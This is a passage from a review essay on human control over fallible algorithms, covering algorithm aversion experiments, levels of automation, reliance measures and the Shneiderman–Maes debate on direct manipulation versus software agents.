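# Expert control over imperfect algorithms: effects on trust, performance and human agency

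## What it means to control an algorithm, and how the effects are measured

A doctor reads a chest scan and concludes that the patient has a harmless scar, but the hospital's software has flagged the same scan as possible cancer. The hospital could let the software's answer stand, let the doctor replace it, or let the doctor point the software at another part of the lung and run it again. It is not obvious which arrangement would find the most cancers, or which one doctors would trust enough to keep using.

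Software of this kind is a fallible algorithm, a system whose predictions or recommendations are useful on average but sometimes wrong. Researchers have compared such systems with experts since at least 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better, but the experts who heard the results did not believe them, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). A better average record does not show who is right about a particular scan, because the doctor may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as an old lung injury the patient mentioned. The doctor also has to answer for the diagnosis. Agency, in this setting, is a person's real power to shape a decision and answer for it, so a doctor who signs whatever appears on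 the screen answers for the diagnosis without shaping it.

### Forms of control

"Control" is a loose word for several different powers, and two experiments on control may have tested quite different things.

Process control is the power to choose how an algorithm is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, let volunteers pick a model's input factors or its training algorithm, the method by which the model learns from past data. Doctors would have process control if they decided which measurements the scan software learns from. Business forecasters often have it already. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who choose the model and its settings can be more satisfied and make fewer corrections afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they do not always find the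 best one.

An expert steers a finished system by telling it what to focus on, case by case, without retraining it. For example, a doctor might direct the software to a different region of the lung. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 online volunteers played a game with an AI partner, and they usually chose a partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with fixed or hidden settings.

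Outcome control is the power to change or reject an algorithm's output. It ranges from making small permitted corrections to having complete freedom to change the answer. The standard example is a forecast that people may adjust, sometimes only slightly, as in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Outcome control differs from transparency, which lets people see how a model works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that a tangible sense of control may do more to persuade people to accept an algorithm than seeing how it works. In an override, the most direct use of outcome control, the expert replaces the algorithm's answer, as the doctor does by writing "scar" where the software had "cancer".

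In delegation, the machine handles a whole case or task and no human decides on it. A hospital might let software issue the reports for scans the software rates as clearly normal, and send the rest to doctors. The expert controls only which cases go where, and sometimes the machine decides that too. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe a large body of theory on "deferral", in which an AI system is designed to pass some cases to a person. They point out that only one party then judges each case, so human and machine judgments are never combined.

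An override is harder for the expert than process control, because the expert has to notice that a particular answer is wrong, whereas process control takes general knowledge of what predicts the outcome.

### Levels of automation

An older tradition describes the division of labour between person and computer on a single scale, from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where a human operator supervises a partly independent machine. The everyday examples below come from Mutlu's *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides.

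| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | A plain text editor |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A search engine's results |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A weekly playlist of 30 songs |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A route on a map |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A drafted email reply |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | Autocorrect |
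| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A spam filter |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Background app updates |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | A self-adjusting thermostat |
| 10 | Acts on its own, with no human say | Anti-lock brakes |

Mutlu singles out two thresholds. Up to level 5, nothing happens until the person acts, whereas at level 6 the system goes ahead unless the person stops it. Autocorrect fits level 6 only loosely, because it changes the word and then lets the writer undo the change. The second threshold is between levels 7 and 8, where the system stops automatically telling the person what it has done, so the person may never learn that something needed correcting.

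In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a task contains four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They argued that designers can automate each function to a different level. The scan software might process and measure the image without human help, suggest a diagnosis at level 4, and play no part in treatment. A single automation level for the whole clinic would hide most of these differences. The scale also assumes that every increase in automation reduces the person's control, which later critics dispute. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels.

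American medicine now has a scale of its own, for the codes with which doctors report their services. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. Assistive software supplies data that a doctor must interpret. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and the doctor may adjust its settings to suit the clinical context, which is a form of steering. Autonomous software draws its own conclusions, at three levels:

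- At Level I a doctor must decide whether to implement or reject each recommendation.
- At Level II the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to negate an action before it happens.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a doctor intervenes.

Level I corresponds roughly to level 4 or 5 on the older scale, and Level II to level 6. "Autonomous" here therefore includes software whose advice has no effect until a doctor accepts it, so the label alone does not reliably show who is in control. The categories still matter in practice. The association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026) reports 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

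### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's stated belief that a system is capable and serves their interests. Reliance is how far the person's decisions actually follow the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance is acting on that party's advice. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they trust its software, their answers don't show what they do when the software contradicts them. A doctor may distrust the software but use it because the hospital requires it, or praise it but ignore it.

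Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found little agreement on how to do it. Some studies count how often people end up agreeing with the system, but that count is nearly useless as a measure of appropriate reliance because it includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer anyway.

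The more informative measures require a record of the person's answer before they saw the advice. The person's first answer, the machine's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Two ratios capture most of the information in these patterns. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the right answer. A doctor who always follows the software scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

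### Algorithm aversion, automation bias and algorithm appreciation

Doctors can rely on an algorithm too little or too much. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it err. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both in an aircraft-identification task given to members of the public and to a sample from West Point, the US military academy. It counted rejecting correct advice as aversion, and the rate was 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the West Point sample. In both groups, aversion was more common than accepting incorrect advice.

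Labels such as algorithm aversion need some care because the same disposition can harm one decision and help another. A doctor who is wary of software will reject both good and bad advice. Campagner and colleagues' table of the eight patterns lists algorithm aversion as a habit that helps people who rightly resist a machine's wrong advice. Whether wariness is a fault depends on how often the software is wrong when the doctor disagrees with it, which attitude questionnaires cannot measure.

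Nor is aversion the normal starting point. Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise. Their measure, weight on advice, is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph after receiving the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The experimenters call this preference algorithm appreciation. Academic researchers who saw the materials for the attraction study predicted the opposite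 result.

This is compatible with the 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Before seeing any mistakes, their participants either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Appreciation was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment instead of a stranger's, with the share who chose the algorithm's estimate falling from 88% to 66%.

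Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People modestly favoured AI (d = 0.27, where d is a difference in standard deviations) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans, by a larger margin (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer humans for skin-cancer diagnosis because they want personal attention, even where AI is at least as good as a doctor. Appreciation of AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

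### The three arms of a fair test

To learn whether an arrangement improves decisions, researchers need to test the human alone, the machine alone, and the two together on comparable cases whose true answers they can establish. Many studies leave out the machine alone, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish between two results that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) separate in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Human augmentation means that the pair does better than the human alone, while human-AI synergy means that it does better than either the human or the machine alone. Synergy is the same as complementarity, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines as the team having a strictly lower average error than either member alone.

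A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A doctor and a program each check 100 scans for cancer, and then the doctor checks them again while able to see the program's answers.

| What each concludes separately | Scans | Doctor alone, right | Software alone, right | Doctor with software, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, software right | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
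| Doctor right, software wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **80** | **76** |

The doctor diagnoses 70 scans correctly alone and 76 with the software, so researchers who compared only these two conditions would report a success. The software alone diagnoses 80 correctly, so on the same data the doctor's involvement reduces the number of correct diagnoses by four.

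Where the four went is easy to trace. If the doctor never departs from an answer on which both agree, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, then only the two middle rows can make a difference:

- pair minus software = overrides that fixed an error − overrides that made one = 4 − 8 = −4
- pair minus doctor = advice that fixed an error − advice that introduced one = 12 − 6 = +6

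Complementarity therefore requires the doctor's good overrides to outnumber the bad ones, which is possible even if the doctor alone is no more accurate than the software. A doctor who always told right advice from wrong would read 90 scans correctly, missing only the ten that both misread. In this example, relative AI reliance is 60% (12 of 20) and relative self-reliance is 40% (4 of 10), yet the doctor's final answer matches the software's on 88 of 100 scans. A hospital that looked only at agreement would conclude that the doctor relies heavily on the software, but would miss how often the doctor rejects correct advice and accepts wrong advice.

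Counting correct answers gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, although hospitals do not consider them equally bad. A doctor who confirms cancer only when both the doctor and the algorithm see it will raise fewer false alarms, while one who confirms it when either sees it will miss fewer tumours. Total accuracy alone cannot show which policy is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

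Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI, but only 171 included the third arm, a test of the AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but in those 171 comparisons the human and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

### Volunteers and experts

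Most of this evidence comes from people who are not experts in the task. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. These participants rarely have information that the machine lacks, so they can add little when it is wrong. They are also not held accountable for the results and have no long experience of the system's mistakes. Experts differ on all these points, and the differences may not all affect overrides in the same way. Having information that the machine lacks should make experts' overrides better, while confidence in their own judgment may only make them more frequent.

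Few studies directly compare experts with lay people, and their results conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did, though the studies also differed in many other respects. Algorithm aversion was no different at West Point than among the public. Logg and colleagues, however, gave the same advice to 301 lay people and 70 American national-security professionals, and the professionals discounted it whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. The accuracy result rests on three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly off, giving a 12% chance to an event that then took place. The study is weak evidence that experts in general override algorithms badly, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that an expert will use an algorithm as a volunteer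 does.

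## The case that a little control makes people use a better forecast

An accurate forecast does little good if people refuse to use it, as many professionals do. Dietvorst and his co-authors cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. The main argument for outcome control is that people reject a good algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong, but will accept it if they can change its answers a little. Because small changes do little damage, the adjusted forecast can still do more good than a more accurate one that people ignore.

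### Losing confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. They then forecast the applicant's later success as a percentile, roughly the percentage of classmates the applicant would outperform. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Over 15 practice cases, some participants saw how the model did, some saw how they did, and some saw both, while a fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their cash bonus for the next ten applicants.

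Across this and four further studies, people made 15–29% more error than the model when forecasting students' success, and 90–97% more when ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The 741 participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

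The participants' confidence ratings help explain the result. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's results gave it 2.49. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would choose it.

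Participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, as in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Although this comparison is between separate experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be strongest in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, which would include most experts. Fewer people chose the model when the bonus required a forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within 5, because the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

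### Letting people change the forecast

In 2018 Dietvorst and the same two co-authors tested a remedy. They asked people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts for a bonus of up to $5. One group had to choose in advance between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and only 32% chose the model. When people could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. When they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. Both of these groups were more accurate than the group that couldn't change the model's forecasts, because more of their members used the model.

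A fourth group saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked, without having to commit to anything. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average, and none of them had an average error above 28 points. Very large errors were much more common among people who had turned the model down and forecast without seeing it.

In Study 2, the researchers tested how much control people need. They recruited 816 online workers and again gave one group a model it could not adjust, which 47% of that group chose to use. Other groups could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, and 71%, 71% and 68% of them chose it. Being able to adjust forecasts by even 2 points made people much more likely to choose the model, and higher limits had no detectable further effect.

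Neither study shows how people respond to the model after seeing its mistakes, which is when the 2015 participants stopped using it. Study 3 therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 818 online workers to use the model alone, adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. The participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round.

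More than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points, 53% chose to do so again, as did 51% of those who had been able to adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and those limited to 10 points were no less satisfied than those with no limit.

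Among people who could adjust the model in round one, 30% chose to give up that control and use it unaltered in round two, compared with 12% of those who had used it unaltered the first time. The people who could adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because people in the model-only group made no forecasts of their own in round one and so never received a score that might have lowered their confidence in themselves. This makes the result weaker evidence that a hospital could win doctors over gradually.

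### What the adjustments cost

The average errors in round two depended on the method people had chosen:

| Method chosen for round two | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecast alone | 24.50 |

The small advantage of limited adjustment over the model alone could easily be due to chance (p = .331, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal), so it is no good evidence of complementarity. People also chose their own method, so those who forecast alone may have differed from the others in skill or care.

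Random assignment removes that difficulty in round one, and the results there favour control less. People who had to use the model unaltered made significantly smaller errors than people who could change it freely (p = .021). They also did slightly better than people who could change it by up to 10 points, but that difference was not significant (p = .531). So when everybody had to use the model in some way, the freedom to alter it lowered accuracy. Dietvorst and his co-authors acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, and argue that organisations may have to accept this error to reduce error overall. Sele and Chugunova reported a similar trade-off in 2024, when putting a human in the loop raised the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

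A little algebra shows when the trade is worthwhile. Let *m* be the model's average error and *h* the error of people who forecast alone. A share *a*₀ of people use the model when they cannot change it, and a larger share *a*₁ use it when they can. Their changes add *d* to the model's error. The average error in each case is:

- without control: *a*₀*m* + (1 − *a*₀)*h*
- with control: *a*₁(*m* + *d*) + (1 − *a*₁)*h*

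Control reduces the average error if the second quantity is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

*d* < (*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*h* − *m*) ÷ *a*₁

The gain on the right comes from people who use the model only because they have some control over it, each of whom replaces an error of *h* with one of about *m*. The gain is divided by *a*₁ because everyone who uses the model may make its forecasts worse, including those who would have used it anyway.

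Adoption rates in Study 2 were 0.47 without control and about 0.70 with it, and errors in the second round of Study 3 were 18.2 for the model and 24.5 for people alone. The limit on *d* is then 0.23 × 6.3 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.1 points. Free adjustment added about 2.05 points of error in Study 3 (20.25 − 18.20), which would cancel almost all of the gain from higher adoption and leave the average error at about 21.5 points with or without control. Adjustment within 10 points added no error, so the average would fall to about 19.9. If everyone simply used the model, it would be 18.2.

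These figures are only illustrative because they combine two studies, rely on self-selected groups, and assume the same adoption rate for free adjustment as for limited adjustment. In Study 1, where so few people accepted the fixed model, the same calculation would give an allowable added error of about 3.6 points.

The formula is more useful for showing what the argument depends on. If nobody would use a fixed model, *a*₀ is zero, and control improves accuracy as long as the altered forecasts are better than unaided ones. If people are as accurate as the model, *h* − *m* is zero, and adopting the model does not improve accuracy. If an employer can make everyone use the model, *a*₀ is 1, and control improves accuracy only if the adjustments improve the forecasts.

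Employers can often require employees to follow an algorithm. Dietvorst and his co-authors reply that employees tied completely to an imperfect algorithm may become dissatisfied or press for a change. People with no control were less satisfied in Study 3, which supports the first part of this reply. But the study lasted only two short rounds and could not show whether dissatisfied employees would get an algorithm withdrawn.

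Limiting adjustments seems to offer most of the benefit with little downside. The best evidence comes from round two, where people who were offered limited adjustment as an option made smaller errors than people who were offered free adjustment instead. This comparison includes everyone in each group, whatever they chose. The limit worked by keeping people close to the model's forecasts. That helps when the model has all the information the person has, but, as the researchers recognise, a tight limit would also stop a doctor with private information from making a large and necessary correction.

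Limits on the size of an adjustment also suit numerical forecasts better than choices between categories. A forecaster can change a sales figure by 5%, but a doctor deciding whether a patient has cancer or a scar cannot partly adjust the diagnosis. The closest equivalent in Study 1 was the right to overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A hospital could limit overrides in the same way, but a doctor who had reached the limit would then have to sign a diagnosis even if he or she believed it was wrong.

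### Replications

The increase in adoption has replicated reasonably well in other forecasting tasks. The table gives the share of people who chose the model in each experiment.

| Experiment | What people forecast | Fixed model | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst (2018), Study 1 | Test scores | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst (2018), Study 2 | Test scores | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Share prices | 44% | 69% |
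| *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* | Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

Control raised adoption by 21 to 25 percentage points, except in the first experiment, where the effect was larger. About a quarter to a third of people still preferred to forecast alone.

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues had 157 German students forecast an artificial share price over ten periods, with help from an algorithm that made the best possible use of the available information. Students in one group could change the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5.

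In the bicycle experiment, Lasse Bohlen and colleagues asked 280 people to predict hourly rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the researchers told participants that the model was off by about 80. The mean error was 128.3 among people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all, 109.5 among those who could adjust it by up to 50 bicycles, and 100.0 among those who could use it freely. Both groups with some control did significantly better than the group without it, and the difference between those two groups was not significant.

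This is consistent with Study 3, in which free adjustment was harmful. Everyone in the free-use group saw the model's forecasts, because they did not have to decide whether to accept the model. In the other two groups, people who rejected the model worked without it, and their large errors raised the average. The free-use group's mean error of 100.0 was still well above the model's own error of about 80, so its members would have done better, on average, to leave the forecasts unchanged.

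The formula permits much more added error here than it did for test scores. If people who accepted the fixed model had its error of about 80, those who rejected it must have been off by roughly 180 to produce the group's mean of 128.3. The permissible added error is then about 30 bicycles, while limited adjustment appears to have added only about five. This is again a rough calculation from self-selected groups, but it shows that control helps most when people who reject the model do very badly without it, so the same policy could barely offset its added error in one task and help a great deal in another.

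Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Some participants may have done so, but luck is also a likely explanation. Anyone who makes small changes to 20 good forecasts will sometimes do slightly better than the model by chance, while someone who forecasts without seeing its predictions will rarely get close to its accuracy.

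Half of the participants also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. This made little difference to adoption (63.9% against 60.2%). Mean error fell from 115.9 to 108.8, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from transparency.

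The evidence for process control is weaker. Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were more willing to use a model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could change its inputs. Having both process control and outcome control had no more effect than having either alone. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group of students decide how much weight the algorithm would give to market sentiment, one of its four inputs. In that group, 58.5% chose the algorithm, compared with 44.2% in the group offered a fixed algorithm, but with only about 50 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

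More control over a model's workings can also do harm. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, showing users the components of a forecast reduced harmful adjustments, but letting them adjust those components led to the most harmful adjustments.

Cheng and Chouldechova also tried to replicate the original result for outcome control on two websites that recruit people for online studies. They confirmed it only in part and pointed out problems with reproducibility. The effect is therefore well supported but not universal.

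### Why a small amount of control is enough

One explanation for why people value the right to move a forecast by even two points is that they want to correct errors. Dietvorst and his co-authors started from this idea, and cite an older suggestion by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn that people expect algorithms to err but believe humans can be perfect. On this view, someone who rejects a model because they can't stop it from making avoidable mistakes would accept it if they could step in.

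Study 2 fits this explanation badly. A two-point change does little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people who wanted to correct errors should have valued a 10-point allowance much more highly, though they may not have worked out how little two points would achieve. The average adjustments don't settle whether people were trying to correct errors. People moved the model's forecasts by averages of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 points under the three limits, between half and two-thirds of what they were allowed. They could have made small changes throughout, or gone to the limit in some cases and changed nothing in others. The second pattern is what one would expect from people who thought they had spotted particular mistakes.

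Another explanation is that people want agency for its own sake. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list several reasons why someone might prefer to choose even if the result is worse. The person may value choosing in itself, may want the credit or blame, or may hope to learn from mistakes. Sunstein and Gaffe concede that these motives are hard to tell apart in practice, and that some people find choosing stressful and would welcome an algorithm that did it for them. Most of their examples are personal, such as planning a holiday or making decisions about one's own body, and it is less obvious why people would want control over a forecast of a stranger's maths score.

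Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured how much people will give up for control. In each of three experiments, about 210 people compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each option either gave the participant the final say or did not, and promised either a better or a worse result. The first experiment used an imaginary investment with an expected return of 3% or 21%. Differences in return accounted for 20–26% of the variation in people's preferences, and differences in control for only 1–2%. In the second experiment, participants had a real pound to invest, and control had no significant effect.

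The third experiment was about dating, where the algorithm or the human expert would pick a partner with 75% or 95% accuracy. Control accounted for 13–15% of the variation, more than accuracy did. People slightly preferred the human expert, but they had no significant preference for human or machine in either of the investment experiments.

The three experiments don't show a general desire for agency. Control made a large difference to the forecasters and almost none to the investors, even though forecasting test scores for a bonus is more like investing than dating. The kind of control may explain the difference. The investors could only accept or reject a whole recommendation whose expected return they already knew, so they had little reason to think that having a say would earn them more. The forecasters could hope that it would increase their bonus. Overall, the evidence suggests that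 people want to be able to step in when they think they see a mistake, and that they pay little attention to how much stepping in can achieve. In more personal decisions, they also seem to value choosing for its own sake.

People also want some control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and his co-authors offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five points raised acceptance of the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, close to the increase for the algorithm's (46% to 69%). Control may therefore do more to make people willing to commit to any imperfect advice than to reduce a specific distrust of algorithms.

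Whether a token allowance is enough to win acceptance affects what an employer owes the people who use the system. If it is enough, an employer could offer an allowance that changes almost nothing. Gubaydullina and colleagues cite earlier researchers' suggestion that even an illusion of freedom might overcome aversion. But a two-point allowance gives people very little agency. A doctor who could change a cancer risk estimate from 62% to 64% might be happier with the software without having much more say in the diagnosis.

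### From volunteers to professionals

All the adoption figures in this argument come from students, other laboratory volunteers and online workers, none of whom had private information. Most of them also had to commit to the model or reject it before they began, and those who rejected it never saw its forecasts. Professionals usually see the output case by case and decide then what to do with it, as the experiments' free-use groups did. Without control, they may read the forecast and ignore it, which the take-it-or-leave-it design does not measure.

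Dietvorst and his co-authors wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Later experiments that give professionals the same choice between a fixed and an adjustable model are hard to find. Business research has focused on how best to use professionals' judgment once they are working with an algorithm. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, for example, combined a laboratory experiment with a field study and found that an algorithm trained partly on human judgments was more accurate than one whose output people adjusted. Training an algorithm this way might retain what planners know without letting them spoil individual forecasts, but it could also remove the sense of control that made volunteers accept the model.

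*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. The algorithm would have run without the merchants, so their control cannot have raised profits by increasing adoption. Profits rose because their changes were good on balance, unlike the volunteers' free adjustments.

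## The case that automation and human agency can increase together

People who could adjust a forecasting model were more willing to use it, but they often made its forecasts worse. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, think good design can often avoid this trade-off. They want tools that automate more of the work and also give users more say over the result. One of them, the University of Washington computer scientist Jeffrey Heer, argues in *Agency plus Automation* (2019) that the long focus on full automation has led engineers to neglect a promising kind of system, in which software enriches people's intellectual work instead of replacing it.

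### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated twice in public how much of a computer's work its user should direct. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he coined for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, act in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted each person's age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases than expected had taken longer. The chart also had odd lines of dots that his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found drug busts in a single county, where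 everyone had come in on the same day on the same charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program software to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on them without waiting for instructions. Her laboratory's Letizia followed a person's web browsing, extracted common keywords from the pages and looked ahead through the links. She pointed out that a computer once held only what its owner put there, whereas the web was too large and disorderly to display and changed constantly. Most users were no longer professionals, and they had more and more to keep track of. Maes expected overloaded people to delegate work to software, as they already did to human assistants.

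Her argument requires only that people run out of attention, not that agents be better than people at any particular task. Better displays ease that problem but don't remove it, since somebody still has to look at them. On the other side, supporters of direct manipulation held that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, according to the press release for the conference CHI 97 (1997). That looks doubtful as a general rule, since the investors in Schaap and Bosse's experiments cared little about having the final say.

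During one of the debates, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and most of his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use an agent well. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the manufacturer for not showing where it was focusing, and the colleague who used it.

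Shneiderman returned to the dispute years later in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He granted that both approaches have value, but called it dangerous to start from machine autonomy. He argued that people remain responsible for what they do with automation, so they have to be able to anticipate what it will do. He also objected that autonomy takes away people's chances to do everyday things for themselves. Instead of a robot that clears an older person's table, he proposed a small dishwasher built into the table, so that the person could slide the plates in without help.

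### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale made designers think they had to choose between them. He replaced the scale with a chart that gives each its own axis, so a system can score high on both.

One of his examples is a phone camera. It is highly automated, adjusting focus and exposure and compensating for shaking hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it and decides what to photograph. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen. This is the simplest form of steering, and it would have saved the photographs of the 1997 debate.

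His medical example is a pump that gives pain relief to patients after surgery. He sketches four designs:

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular times | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for 6–10 minutes |
| **Much automation** | Software chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |

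The design at the bottom right is attractive because it combines the patient's knowledge of their own pain, which sensors can't measure, with the software's ability to keep track of what dose is safe.

More automation doesn't always mean less human control. A camera can focus by itself and still respond to a touch on the screen, and this one example is enough to refute the idea that automation and control are opposite ends of a single scale. But it shows only that the two can increase together in some tasks. They may not do so in reading a scan, and even if they did, the reading might not be more accurate.

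Whether automating the pump gives the patient more control depends on what counts as control. A patient with the manual trigger decides how often to take a known dose, while a patient with the automated one decides when to ask and the software decides how much to give. The patient may well get better relief from the automated pump, and so have more control over the pain, but has less control over the drug. Shneiderman has no measure that would settle the matter, and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do.

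He does not want to maximize both automation and human control in every case. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide anything, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. Aircraft, for instance, have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. This limit is easier to justify than one on a doctor's diagnosis, because no pilot should ever want to use reverse thrust in the air, while nobody can say in advance which diagnoses are always wrong.

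### Work that person and machine both edit

Heer offers a way to reach the goal Shneiderman describes. In Heer's systems, the person and the software work on a "shared representation", a description of the task that both can read and change. Heer (2018) made the same argument in a talk, *Agency + Automation*, and explained three of these systems.

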